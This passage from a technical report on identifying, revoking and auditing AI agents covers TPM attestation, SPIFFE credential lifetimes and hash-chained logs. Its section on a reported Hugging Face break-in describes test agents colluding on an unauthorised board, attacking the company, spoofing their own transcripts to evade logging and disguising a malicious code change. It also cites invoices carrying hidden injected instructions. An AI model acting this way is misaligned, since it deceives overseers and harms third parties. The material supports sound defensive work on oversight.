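The simplest way to hide that agents share a machine is to let one party see the hardware evidence and give everyone else a certificate that doesn't mention the machine. For TPMs, this party is called a privacy certificate authority. Agent 17 creates a different attestation key for each service. The authority uses the enrolment exchange to check that each key is in a genuine TPM, then certifies it without naming the endorsement key. The payment service and the document store can't match their two certificates to each other. The issuer of agent 17's SPIFFE certificate can do much the same.

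Only the authority can now count machines or trace a certificate back to one. This helps in an investigation, but the privacy is lost if the authority shares its records with a service.

Direct anonymous attestation (DAA) removes that risk. An issuer checks the TPM once and gives it a credential for a secret number inside the chip. The TPM can then give a service a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it has a valid credential but reveals nothing else. Even the issuer can't tell which TPM made the proof.

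A service can still recognise a returning TPM if the scheme includes a tag. The service's name determines a base number, and the TPM calculates:

tag = base^secret mod p

Here p is a fixed prime number, and "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. Real schemes use much larger numbers or elliptic curves, but this example uses 997.

| | Payment service, base 12 | Document store, base 20 |
|---|---|---|
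| First server's TPM, secret 5 | 579 | 627 |
| Second server's TPM, secret 7 | 625 | 553 |

If all forty agents use the first server's TPM, the payment service receives the tag 579 forty times, which shows that they share a machine. The document store receives 627, which it can't match to 579. Anyone could find the secret by trial and error with numbers this small, but nobody knows a practical way to find it with numbers as large as those real TPMs use.

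The count is reliable only if the tag comes from a physical TPM. If every agent uses a vTPM with its own secret, the payment service receives forty different tags. DAA has been part of the TPM specifications for about two decades, but AMD doesn't use it to sign the reports of confidential VMs. A service that receives agent 17's raw hardware report can therefore identify the chip that signed it.

AMD's alternative is the provider-level signing key. If the host also blanks the chip ID, reports signed with this key identify the provider but not the machine. The bank gets some evidence of who runs the machine, but not of which building it is in or which hypervisor it runs. However, services can't count the provider's machines or refuse a single faulty one. If someone extracted the key, services might have to reject reports from every machine that uses it.

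Rezabek and colleagues suggest also hiding the provider's name. The VM would prove in zero knowledge that its certificates lead to one of several approved providers and that its TPM and processor evidence match. They haven't built this, and they expect it to be hard to persuade providers to publish the necessary lists.

| Method | Who can count the machines | Who can trace a bad request to a machine |
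|---|---|---|
| Chip's own key | Every service that sees the report | Every service that sees the report |
| Privacy certificate authority | The authority | The authority |
| DAA with a fixed tag | Each service, among its own callers | Nobody, from the tag alone |
| DAA without a fixed tag | Nobody | Nobody |
| Provider-level key | The provider | The provider, if it keeps records |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an approved provider | Nobody, from the proof alone | Nobody, from the proof alone |

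All these methods can hide a machine only among many others. If an authority certifies TPMs for only one customer with one server, anyone can guess which machine is behind the certificate.

### Who needs to know about the machine

Drake argues that AI agents should be identifiable across services. On this view, machines don't share people's claim to pseudonyms, which protect dignity and free expression, and a permanent identifier lets others collect evidence about an agent that misbehaves. That is a good reason to give agent 17 a stable name at the payment service, but a weaker reason to use the same name everywhere, because agent 17's records also contain information about its client. For example, an agent that asks medical questions for someone can reveal that person's illnesses.

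Drake's version 03 lets an agent prove its trust tier without revealing its identifier. But the marketplace then couldn't distinguish one sovereign agent making forty requests from forty sovereign agents making one each. Giving each agent a separate tag for each service would let the marketplace count agents while still preventing services from comparing records.

For free trials, votes and product reviews, such a tag is probably the best compromise, as long as the service doesn't count each machine as one customer. A rented cloud server may run agents for forty unrelated customers, and a rich customer can buy many servers. A limit per customer is fairer where the service already checks who its customers are.

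The case for identifying the machine is stronger when safety depends on it. If three agents must approve a large transfer so that one hacked server can't authorise it alone, someone has to check that they run on three servers. Tags from three TPMs aren't enough, because one server could relay requests to the other two. The bank with confidential files also needs to identify the machine, because its protection depends on who can open the server's case. The bank and whoever checks the three agents have good reason to demand evidence like DCEA's, even if the operator would rather not reveal the location.

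The payment service mainly needs agent 17's own name and key, and the name of the firm liable for it. It can block agent 17 without the chip ID. Its verifier needs the hardware evidence to reject outdated firmware and to notice if agent 17 appears on two machines at once. The verifier could keep the chip ID confidential unless an investigation has to establish which agents shared the server.

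## Revoking one agent without stopping the others

When agent 17 starts paying invoices that nobody approved, the payment service can stop those payments within seconds by refusing agent 17's public key. Clawdentity's *Revocation Model*, the documentation of a small agent-identity project, calls this local blocking. It works only at the gateway that applies it, so agent 17 can still read the client's files in the document store and send email from the client's address. To cut agent 17 off everywhere, somebody has to withdraw something that all these services rely on and that agent 18 doesn't need.

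### What can be withdrawn

| Item withdrawn | Agents stopped | Who can do it | What agent 17 can try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session token | 1, at one service | The authorization server that issued it, or the service | Get another token with its certificate |
| Credential, here the certificate | 1 | The issuer | Renew it, if the issuer still allows that |
| Instance key | 1 | The issuer, or each service for itself | Generate a new key and enrol again |
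| Permission to receive released keys | 1, or 20 if the policy checks only for image A | Whoever controls the key broker's policy | Keep using the keys it already has |
| Software image | 20 | The verifier, or whoever supplies its reference values | Restart from another approved image |
| Firmware version | 40, plus agents on other servers with that version | The verifier, usually after a warning from AMD | Attest again after an update |
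| Host | 40 | The issuer or verifier, by refusing the chip; the firm, by switching it off | Move to another server |

The options in the last three rows stop too many agents when only one is misbehaving, but they suit a shared fault. If a bug in image A lets instructions hidden in an invoice take over one agent, the same invoice will also work on agent 18, so it makes sense to stop all twenty copies.

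Revoking the issuer's own signing key affects even more agents. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists commands to prepare a new signing key, switch to it, mark the old one as tainted and remove it from the set that services trust. Once services receive the new set, they reject every certificate that the old key signed, including those of other agents. This is the remedy for a stolen issuer key, but it is far too broad for stopping agent 17.

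### Lists, online checks and expiry

A valid signature and a future expiry date show that somebody issued a credential and that nobody altered it, but not that it hasn't been revoked, as *Provable Authority* (2026) points out. A service can check for revocation using a list or an online check, or the issuer can make credentials expire so quickly that they rarely need to be revoked.

A revocation list is a signed file of the serial numbers of cancelled certificates. Teleport's *Workload Identity Revocations* describes lists for SPIFFE certificates, in which an operator looks up a certificate's serial number in the audit log and adds it. Adding one number wouldn't be enough with SPIRE, because the helper renews a certificate at half its lifetime by default, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*. Agent 17 therefore normally has two valid certificates, and the operator has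 to list both and stop the renewals so that it doesn't get a third.

Many services also never read the revocation list. Smallstep, a company that sells certificate software, says most TLS software outside web browsers doesn't check revocation by default. Smallstep favours short-lived certificates, but Teleport, which provides revocation lists, also advises customers to check for support before relying on them.

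Even services that read the list may have an old copy. *zk-X509* (2026), a proposal for proving identity on a blockchain, gives a typical update period of 24 hours, and up to 72 for some Korean authorities. In that design the certificate's holder supplies the list, so a holder whose certificate is on the latest list can supply an older list that is still formally valid. The payment service should therefore download the list itself.

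An online check asks the issuer whether a credential is still valid each time an agent uses it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers the extra network call acceptable in most cases. It is harder to decide what the payment service should do when the issuer doesn't answer. If the service accepts the request anyway, an attacker who can block the connection can keep agent 17 active. If it refuses, an outage stops all forty agents. The system in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) refuses only high-consequence actions when fresh revocation data is missing. The payment service could likewise hold only large payments.

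Short-lived certificates remove the need for a revocation list or a revocation check. The issuer stops renewing agent 17's certificate, which soon expires, and any service that checks expiry dates then rejects it. DigiCert (2024) reports that industry rules for the public web let issuers omit revocation information from certificates that last less than ten days. Ten days is far too long for agent 17, which could make 2,000 payments in that time at the earlier rate of 200 a day.

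### One hour or five minutes

The table compares SPIRE's default lifetimes of one hour for certificates and five minutes for signed tokens. All forty agents renew their credentials halfway through the lifetime.

| | One-hour certificate | Five-minute certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Time between renewals | 30 min | 2.5 min |
| Certificates issued per hour | 40 × 2 = 80 | 40 × 24 = 960 |
| Longest that agent 17 can stay active | 60 min | 5 min |
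| Average time it stays active | 45 min | 3.75 min |
| Issuer outage before the first certificate expires | 30 min | 2.5 min |

The average applies if the issuer cuts off agent 17 at a random moment, when its newest certificate has between half and all of its lifetime left.

*Solving the Bottom Turtle* (Feldman, Fox and colleagues, 2020), a book about SPIFFE, warns that shorter certificate lifetimes increase the signing load in proportion. This hardly matters for forty agents. They need 960 certificates an hour, or about one every four seconds, and SPIRE by default accepts up to 500 signing requests a second from one network address.

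Requiring new hardware evidence at every renewal adds more overhead. At Omega's 8.3 s per attestation, it would take up 5.5% of agent 17's time (8.3 ÷ 150). The issuer could reasonably ask for new evidence every half hour and renew the certificate without it in between, because the issuer can still refuse any renewal.

The other drawback is that a server outage of less than two minutes can stop an agent. When the SPIRE helper can't reach the server, it waits 5 s before trying again and then makes each wait 1.5 times as long as the last. Apart from some randomness, it tries about 5, 13, 24, 41, 66, 104 and 161 s after the first failure. If the server comes back after 110 s, the helper doesn't try again until 161 s, but a five-minute certificate that was due for renewal at the first failure expires at 150 s. The operator can prevent this by capping the wait at, say, 30 s.

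With that cap, five minutes seems the better choice for agents that handle money. But a hijacked agent that makes one payment a second could still make 300 in that time. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests limiting both how long a credential lasts and how many times an agent can use it. Allowing only ten payments per credential would limit the damage no matter how late the revocation arrives, as long as the payment service counts the payments and the issuer limits new credentials.

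### The procedure for agent 17

After the payment service has blocked agent 17's key, the firm and the issuer should take these steps in order:

1. Deny renewal. The issuer deletes agent 17's registration entry and bans the SPIRE helper in its VM. SPIRE can also evict a helper, but only a ban stops it from attesting again. The server reloads its entries every 5 s by default and the helper contacts it just as often, so the change should take effect within about ten seconds. An expiry date on the entry is no substitute, because SPIFFE describes it as a data-management feature rather than a security feature.
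2. Cancel the tokens that agent 17 has already obtained with its certificate at other services. The Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation standard, can spread the news in nearly real time to services that support it. Somebody has to contact the others one by one.
3. Tell the key broker to refuse agent 17. This has to happen before the shutdown, because many systems automatically restart a VM that stops, and the new VM could otherwise collect agent 17's keys and carry on.
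4. Stop the VM. The payment service can't verify this step, since a dishonest operator might only pause the VM, so it should keep refusing the key permanently.
5. Find the copies and sub-agents. The issuer can look up which VMs enrolled under agent 17's name and which forks came from it, and then repeat steps 1 to 4 for each.
6. Confirm that agent 18 still works. One successful payment isn't enough. If somebody banned image A by mistake, agent 18 would carry on with its current certificate and fail up to an hour later. Somebody should make agent 18 renew its certificate immediately and then send a small payment.

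The ban in step 1 affects only agent 17 because its VM has its own helper. In the usual SPIRE arrangement, with one helper for the whole host, the same command would cut off all forty agents.

Step 5 is the least certain. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes signed records that contain an agent's instance identifier and a reference to its parent. An investigator could search for records that name agent 17 as the parent, then for records that name those children as parents, until no more turn up. But a sub-agent that borrowed agent 17's credentials leaves no record of its own. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) write in *Who Governs the Machine?* that agents pass credentials along chains whose trust relationships are rarely checked cryptographically.

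Sub-agents can also lose their authority automatically. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing scheme in which a sub-agent's credentials depend on regular proof that its parent is still running. When the proofs stop, the sub-agent keeps its authority only for a limited time, called the zombie window. A hijacked parent could presumably keep sending proofs, so the issuer must be able to stop those proofs.

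A sub-agent may have two parents. Suppose agents 17 and 18 share a currency-conversion agent, and agent 17 is revoked. Stopping the shared agent would disrupt agent 18, but leaving it running might let it finish agent 17's work. *VERA* (2026) aims to revoke a single link in such a network while keeping agents active if they have another valid authorisation.

### Work that other services have already accepted

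Suppose agent 17 scheduled a midnight payment before anyone noticed the problem. The firm completes all six steps by two in the afternoon, but the payment service still pays at midnight because it checked agent 17's authority only when it accepted the order.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a protocol in which every grant of authority has a version number, called an epoch. A coordinator first retires the current epoch, so nobody can issue new authority under it. Each service then installs a fence, a check at the moment of payment that rejects anything from the old epoch. The services also account for messages between them, since an order could be in transit while both sender and receiver report that they have no work left. Shared workers may continue only after switching to an authority that doesn't depend on the retired one.

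The result is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". If a service doesn't reply, the result is indeterminate. This rule also makes sense for agent 17, because if the document store doesn't reply, it may not have cancelled the token.

In Zhu and Wang's tests, a late action got through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only retired the epoch. Two runs that also installed the fence blocked it. All 17 tests gave the expected result, but none used real outside services, so they support the protocol's logic more than its practicality. Without such a protocol, the payment service can still search its queue for orders signed with agent 17's key and hold them.

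### How revocation fails

Short credential lifetimes can add up. If agent 17 exchanges a five-minute certificate for a one-hour token just before the certificate expires, it can stay active for 65 minutes after the issuer's last renewal. The firm therefore has to add up the lifetimes in the longest chain of credentials.

Cached attestation results cause a similar delay. If a verifier withdraws its approval of image A but the document store keeps earlier results for a day, the store can go on accepting all twenty copies for up to a day. SPIRE's server can also cache information about helpers. The default cache time is zero, but raising it to reduce database load may also delay a ban.

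Agent 17 may also have given a credential to another agent. Some tokens let their holder make a more restricted copy without contacting the issuer, so the issuer doesn't know who has the copies. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved". It helps if each token names a key that the caller has to use, as Drake's registry requires. A copied token is then useless without the key, although agent 17 could still sign requests for another agent while agent 17 is running.

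If the forty agents share a database password, as with a shared API key, the firm can't revoke one agent's access without changing the password for all of them. Feldman and colleagues note that every service then has to switch in coordination, and that missing one could cause an outage. The better fix is to give each agent its own database login, or to have the database accept the agents' certificates, before anything goes wrong.

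Reusing an agent's name after revocation can let a compromised agent back in or block an unrelated one. If the payment service blocks only the old key, the firm can start a new VM as agent 17 with a new key and the same poisoned memory. If the service blocks the name, it also blocks any unrelated agent that the firm later gives that name. If a service grants access by name alone, the new agent inherits any permissions that the service didn't remove from the old one.

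### When the firmware is at fault

A flaw in the processor or its firmware can make the hardware reports untrustworthy even when agent 17 has done nothing wrong. Every agent on the affected processors then has to attest again after the flaw is repaired. This repair is called TCB recovery, after the trusted computing base (TCB), which is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold.

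AMD first releases corrected firmware, which server makers test and pass on. The firm installs it, usually by restarting the server, which stops all forty agents. The chip's signing key depends on the chip's secret and the firmware versions, so the update gives the chip a new key. AMD issues a certificate for that key. Old firmware can't calculate the new key, so a host that skips the update can't forge proof of having installed it. Finally, verifiers raise the minimum firmware version they accept.

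The agents also need new signing keys. An attacker may have used the flaw to steal the old ones, and a new attestation report that covers a stolen key would make that key look trustworthy again. Some firmware updates don't require the VMs to restart, so the verifier should also check the firmware version each VM launched with, which AMD's report includes.

At Omega's figures, restarting forty agents itself takes only about 18 minutes, with 725 s to start the VMs one after another and 332 s (40 × 8.3 s) to attest them. By default, SPIRE allows one attestation attempt per second from each network address, so attesting all forty VMs takes at least about 40 s if they share an address.

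A fix can take months to arrive. On 25 September 2024, Google told AMD about a flaw in how its processors checked updates to their microcode, the low-level code inside the processor. Anyone with administrator rights on the host could load altered microcode and undermine SEV-SNP's protection. AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December, and the two companies announced the flaw on 3 February 2025. Until that announcement, a payment service would have had no public warning that a valid hardware report might come from a processor with altered microcode. Even then, server owners still had to install the update.

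Verifiers have to choose when to enforce the new firmware version. If they do so on the day of the announcement, they lock out honest firms whose server makers haven't delivered the update. If they wait a month, a dishonest host can exploit the published flaw in the meantime. The payment service could compromise by accepting the old firmware only for small payments and only until a fixed date.

### Can an identity be revoked, or only its keys?

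Under Drake's draft, an identity can never be revoked, any more than a birth certificate can. A registrar can disable the hardware attached to an identity, but the identifier and its history remain, and the registry never gives the identifier to another agent. Clawdentity's registry, by contrast, can revoke an agent's identity after a key compromise, a retirement or a suspension of ownership, and each gateway rejects the agent once it receives the updated revocation list. *Provable Authority* also treats an agent's registration as revocable.

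The two sides disagree less than it seems, because an agent with no working key can't log in anywhere, whatever its status in the registry. The difference matters when the agent returns. Suppose the firm removes the poisoned invoice from agent 17's memory and wants to put the agent back to work. With a permanent identity, it returns under the same name, and services can still see its record of unapproved payments. If the registry had revoked the identity, the firm could bring the same agent back as agent 41 with a clean record, unless somebody linked the two names.

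Permanent decommissioning also has drawbacks. If the firm had registered the whole server as one identity, decommissioning it over agent 17's payments would strip all forty agents of their registration. Drake's registry never releases a device, so the server's TPM could never support a new identity, even if the decommissioning were a mistake. To guard against such mistakes, version 03 of the draft forbids registrars to decommission an identity merely on suspicion of fraud. This protects honest agents but makes decommissioning much too slow to stop payments in progress.

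Permanent names with revocable keys seem the best combination, as long as each running agent has its own name. The registry should never reassign a name such as "agent 17", and it should let services see when that agent is suspended. A payment service can then refuse the old key forever and decide separately whether to accept a new key under the same name.

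## Keeping a separate record of what each agent did

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. METR, an outside evaluation group, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. Investigators then had to find out which agent did what.

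The first clues pointed only to a company. OpenAI's report says its staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, among files the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

To identify individual agents, METR used their transcripts, which record each agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI provided about 1,300, most of which it had found by searching for the name of the storage area that served as the message board. OpenAI estimated that an earlier set of about 285 transcripts had covered only about 30% of the activity. As a test, METR picked 100 messages at random and had AI agents search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. These agents found the exact action for 93 messages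 and probably the right agent for another six.

The transcripts were flawed as evidence. They didn't record when each action happened, so METR estimated the times from moments when an agent saw a clock. In a test against known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Resets had erased part of the record, and one agent was confused by messages that it had written but didn't remember. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries because agents had tampered with the system that ran their commands.

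The names on the board were also unreliable, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted as another and set off an action it hadn't intended. Some agents then began to sign their messages. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published public keys and signed a total of 429 messages. A signature showed that a message came from whoever had published the key, but nothing outside the board tied the key to a particular agent. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

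Many of OpenAI's agents had shared one login for an internal software repository, but OpenAI removed it from new workloads before the attack, so shared keys do not explain everything that happened. The incident mainly shows how much work it takes to attribute actions afterwards. METR spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credits on its investigation. The firm with forty agents can make such an investigation much easier by keeping a reliable record for each agent from the start.

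### Chaining the entries together

Suppose agent 17 makes three payments and writes a log entry for each. In an ordinary file, anyone with write access could change the second entry and leave no trace. A hash chain makes such changes visible by including the previous hash in each new one:

new hash = H(previous hash ‖ hash of the entry)

This is the same calculation that a TPM uses to extend a PCR. With the toy hash from earlier, the remainder after division by 997, agent 17's log looks like this:

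| Entry | Hash of the entry | Numbers joined | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02, paid invoice 86, €1,200 | 214 | 000214 | 214 |
| 10:05, paid invoice 87, €9,500 | 533 | 214533 | 178 |
| 10:09, paid invoice 88, €4,000 | 671 | 178671 | 208 |

The latest hash, 208, is called the head of the chain. An auditor who knows the head can recalculate it from the entries and check that they are unchanged. If nobody approved invoice 87, somebody may want to hide that payment, and the head shows what they did:

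| Change to the log | Recalculated head |
|---|---|
| None | 208 |
| Amount for invoice 87 changed to €950, which changes that entry's hash to 346 | 644 |
| Entry for invoice 87 deleted | 316 |
| Entry for invoice 88 deleted | 178 |

Deleting the most recent entry is the hardest change to detect, because 178 was the correct head at 10:05 and the shortened log looks like a genuine log that ended earlier. An attacker could also change the amount, recalculate the chain and present 644 as the correct head. The chain is therefore useful only if the auditor gets the latest head from a place the attacker can't change.

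### Signing the head and keeping it safe

Agent 17 can sign the head with the key in its vTPM. The signed message should also contain the number of entries, such as "entry 3, head 208". Agent 18 can't produce that signature, so the signature ties the log to agent 17's VM.

But someone who takes over agent 17 can have the vTPM sign a false head too. The firm can limit this by sending every signed head to an outside party immediately. For example, agent 17 could include its latest head in each payment request, and the payment service could keep the heads it receives. With a real hash, this adds only 32 bytes plus the signature to each request. If agent 17 later signs "entry 3, head 644", the payment service will have two signed heads for entry 3 that can't both be right. The same check can expose a cloned agent if both copies share a signing key, because their logs will soon have different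 entries under the same number.

The VM can also anchor the log in a PCR by extending the register with each entry's hash. If the register starts at 000 and receives 214, 533 and 671, it ends at 208, the same as the head of the log. A quote then gives the auditor a signed copy of the register's value. Someone who takes over agent 17 at 10:10 can add entries but can't remove the payment from 10:05. A runtime register can do the same job on Intel's hardware. This takes little time, since even a physical TPM would need less than 2 s a day to record 200 payments.

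On PCs, software can reset PCRs 16 and 23, so the log has to use another register. If another program in the VM changes that register, its value will no longer match the log. A restart clears the register, and with an ephemeral vTPM it also destroys the key that signed the old quotes. The VM should therefore send out a final quote before it stops and begin the new log with the head of the old one. If the operator switches the VM off without warning, any entries since the last quote are unprotected.

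### Publishing the head in a transparency log

A transparency log is a list that anyone can check and its operator can only add to. Web browsers use such logs to catch wrongly issued certificates. The firm could publish the heads of its agents' logs in a transparency log and keep the entries private.

Transparency logs usually arrange hashes in a tree, so that a reader can check one item without downloading everything. Suppose four agents publish their heads:

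| Step | Numbers joined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 17's head (208) and agent 18's (450) | 208450 | 77 |
| Agent 19's head (612) and agent 20's (129) | 612129 | 968 |
| The two results | 077968 | 202 |

The log's operator signs and publishes 202, the root of the tree. To prove that the tree includes agent 17's head, the operator gives the payment service two numbers, 450 and 968. The service joins 208 and 450 to get 77, then joins 77 and 968 to get 202. For forty agents, the proof needs at most six hashes.

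The operator can also prove that a newer tree contains everything in an older one. A dishonest operator might still show different trees to different readers, so readers have to compare the roots they received. The payment service should also avoid a log that the firm runs.

Publishing log heads more often leaves less time for someone to remove entries unnoticed. If each of the forty agents publishes once an hour, someone who controls a VM and its log could rewrite up to an hour of entries. Publishing every minute cuts that to a minute and produces 57,600 heads a day (40 × 1,440), which a log service should be able to handle.

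### One log per agent, per application or per host

The firm also has to decide how many logs to keep. Omega, for instance, keeps one per application. If the firm did the same, agent 17's entries would go in the same log as those of the other nineteen agents from image A.

| | One per agent | One per application | One per host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in agent 17's log | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| What an investigator of agent 17 has to do | Read the whole log | Pick out agent 17's entries | Pick out agent 17's entries |
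| Whose business the raw log reveals | One client's | Every client whose agents run image A | Every client's |
| What it is good for | Disputes about one agent | A fault in image A | Starts, stops and attacks that affect several agents |

Agents 17 and 18 work for different clients, so it's best to keep their logs separate. The firm should also keep a small log on the host of when each VM started and stopped, since agent 17 can't record its own sudden shutdown.

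Separate logs make it harder to tell the order of events. If agent 17 asks agent 18 for an exchange rate and their clocks disagree, agent 18's answer may appear to come before the question. The agents can avoid this by exchanging their latest heads with each message. If an entry in agent 18's log contains agent 17's head 208, agent 18 must have written that entry after agent 17 paid invoice 88, whatever the clocks show. METR had to reconstruct its timeline without such links.

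If the firm prefers one shared log, it can still produce a separate record for agent 17. Each entry needs the agent's name, a number that counts only that agent's entries, and the hash of that agent's previous entry. The firm can then hand over only agent 17's entries, and the payment service can check that chain without the rest of the log. A jump from entry 41 to entry 43 shows that entry 42 is missing. Each agent should also sign its own entries. Otherwise, whoever runs the shared log could put agent 17's name on something agent 18 did.

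A shared log with only a single chain discloses more about the other agents on the server. To check the log, the payment service needs the hash of every entry that falls between agent 17's own entries. If each of the forty agents makes 200 payments a day, the log grows by 8,000 entries a day, 7,800 of which belong to other agents. The hashes of those 7,800 entries take up only about 250 kB, but their number shows how busy the server is.

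Hashes can also reveal the entries. If agent 18 writes short, predictable entries, someone at the payment service could hash "paid invoice 41" with every plausible amount until one result matches. The firm can prevent this guessing by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it and revealing that number only to people allowed to read the entry. A tree of agents' heads discloses even less, because the proof for agent 17 contains a few combined hashes and no individual entries.

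### Unaltered, complete and true

A log can be impossible to alter and still be wrong, because the chain protects a false log just as well as an accurate one. For example, Agent 17 could leave out the payment for invoice 87, or record €950 when it paid €9,500.

| Property | What secures it | Who has to write the log |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can alter an entry afterwards | A hash chain whose head is kept elsewhere | Anyone, including agent 17 |
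| Nobody can leave an action out | A gateway that logs every request before passing it on | Software that agent 17 can't control or bypass |
| The entry is true | A record from whoever carried out or observed the action | For a payment, the payment service |

An agent that writes its own log can secure only the first property. Every request has to pass through a gateway to make sure that nothing is missing from the log. The gateway writes the entry, waits until the head is safely stored elsewhere, and only then forwards the request. If agent 17 can reach the payment service directly, it can skip the log, so the service should accept only requests that the gateway has countersigned.

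The gateway must run outside agent 17's operating system, because anyone who took over that system could change the gateway. In Omega, the orchestrator can act as the gateway at a more privileged level. If each agent has its own confidential VM, the firm could put the gateway in a separate VM, as Airlock does with its supervisor. But the firm controls the gateway and may want to hide payments itself, so the payment service needs attestation evidence that the gateway runs software that independent experts have reviewed.

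The Hugging Face incident shows that a record kept outside the agent can still be false. METR found that some agents tried to edit or delete log files inside their own containers, but had correctly worked out that these files weren't the authoritative record. Other agents found a way to make one command appear in their transcript while a different command ran. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". This was possible because the agents controlled the system that ran the commands, and the transcript recorded whatever that system reported. METR found only small tests of this kind, and the steps that set them up remained visible in the transcripts, but it couldn't rule out subtler cases.

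The best evidence of a payment comes from the payment service, which records what it paid, to whom, and which key signed the request. If it recorded four payments signed with agent 17's key and the gateway logged three, either the gateway missed one or something else used the key. Comparing the two logs every day would reveal the difference long before anyone needed an investigation.

Even the payment service can't record whether the finance manager really looked at invoice 87, or why agent 17 paid it. An agent's explanation is weak evidence of its reasons. For example, one of the agents at Hugging Face submitted a malicious code change with a harmless-looking description. The log should label such text as the agent's statement and keep it separate from what other systems recorded.

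### Joining the log to attestation evidence

An auditor may also want to know what software was running when agent 17 wrote an entry. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) proposes linking each entry to a hardware attestation of that software. The agent's software keeps a signed record of each action, who authorised it and what resulted. But it can still produce a valid record after somebody has secretly replaced the model or switched off a safety filter. Sokolov compares the signed record to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew, and hardware attestation to a flight recorder sealed by the manufacturer.

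The link works much like putting a key's hash in report data:

1. The agent's software records the outcome of an action and hashes it.
2. An outside verifier supplies a fresh nonce.
3. The software combines the hash with the nonce and asks the TPM for a quote that includes the result.
4. The verifier checks the quote's signature, the nonce and the outcome, and compares the PCRs with the values it expects.

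Sokolov gives each action two verdicts. The action itself is authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate, and the platform is "attested", "contested" (its measurements don't match) or "expired" (the evidence is out of date). An authorised action on a contested platform is the most revealing combination, because the agent's record looks fine but the hardware evidence contradicts it.

Sokolov ran the experiment on a single workstation, using a TPM emulator instead of real security hardware. The test used an invented action record and a simple script in place of a full verifier. One PCR held a made-up number instead of a measurement of an actual model.

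| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct measurements and a fresh nonce | Attested |
| A different number in the model's register | Contested |
| An old quote sent in reply to a new nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome sent with a genuine quote | Rejected |

All four tests came out as intended, which shows that the steps fit together but not that they would withstand an attack. The invented action was always authorised, so the tests covered three of the nine possible pairs of verdicts. An old quote and a forged outcome seem to cause the same mismatch, so a real verifier might need to try earlier nonces to tell which it has received.

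Sokolov also points out that an auditor can't count on getting the same output by running a language model again, because these models often choose their words partly at random. Better hardware wouldn't change this. The attestation quote ties an outcome to a machine in a certain state, but it doesn't prove that the model produced that outcome from the recorded input.

For the forty agents, the design would work best with a vTPM in each VM, because the physical TPM would need about 35 minutes a day to sign 8,000 quotes (8,000 × 0.262 s). An auditor with a register of the vTPMs' attestation keys could also tell agent 17's records from agent 18's.

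### TRACE, a proposed common format

If every firm invents its own log format, the payment service needs different software for each. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification for a common format. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential-computing software, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation announced that it would take over governance of the specification.

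According to Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE, a hardware-backed runtime evidence specification*, a TRACE record covers the environment an agent ran in, its software, the policies that applied, the sensitivity of its data and the tools it used. Infosecurity Magazine reports that TRACE combines existing standards. The record's outer format is the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a standard package for signed claims about a device or its software. The roles of attester, verifier and relying party come from RFC 9334, and a draft called SCITT covers publication in a transparency log.

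The payment service would need fields that distinguish agent 17 from agent 18. EAT has a standard field for a device's unique identifier, but both agents run on the same device. TRACE also builds on SPIFFE, so a record could presumably include an agent's SPIFFE name, although two copies of an agent can share a name.

Developers can already try TRACE, because the project has published reference implementations along with the specification. Its promoters report nearly 135,000 downloads of the reference library in ten weeks, but this is a poor measure of use because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. It is unclear who will run the technical work. Help Net Security named the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, but Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of the group from their statements.

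OPAQUE cites the Hugging Face incident as evidence that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove what a system did. Its chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, says that if TRACE were in general use, people could prove what agents "actually did". The point about written policies is fair, but the vendor's promise of proof goes too far. A hardware-backed record can show which software and policies were loaded. Whether its list of tool calls is complete and true still depends on which component wrote the list and whether the agent could interfere with it.

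The payment service could check whether TRACE records tell the agents apart by asking the firm for one record from agent 17 and one from agent 18, made while both were doing the same kind of work. If the records differ only in their times and payments, they identify image A but not the agent. The service should then ask the firm to add each agent's attested public key and to show that the gateway, not the agent, wrote the entries.

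## Judging what can still go wrong: leaks, extracted keys and misled agents

Even if the firm gives each of its forty agents a separate confidential VM, key and log, the payment service could still pay an invoice that nobody approved. Agent 18 might learn agent 17's key through the hardware they share. The operator might extract the key that signs hardware reports and use it to forge reports for agents that don't exist. Or the genuine agent 17 might obey an instruction hidden in an invoice.

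### What agent 18 can learn from a shared processor

AMD's hardware encrypts each VM's data on its way to the memory chips. The data is unencrypted inside the processor, where the forty VMs share many circuits, including the cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. Agent 18 can't read agent 17's data there, but agent 18's own reads take longer after agent 17 has pushed agent 18's data out of the cache. If agent 17's signing code uses different parts of memory for different keys, these delays can reveal part of the key. Researchers call a leak through timing or some other by-product of computation a side channel.

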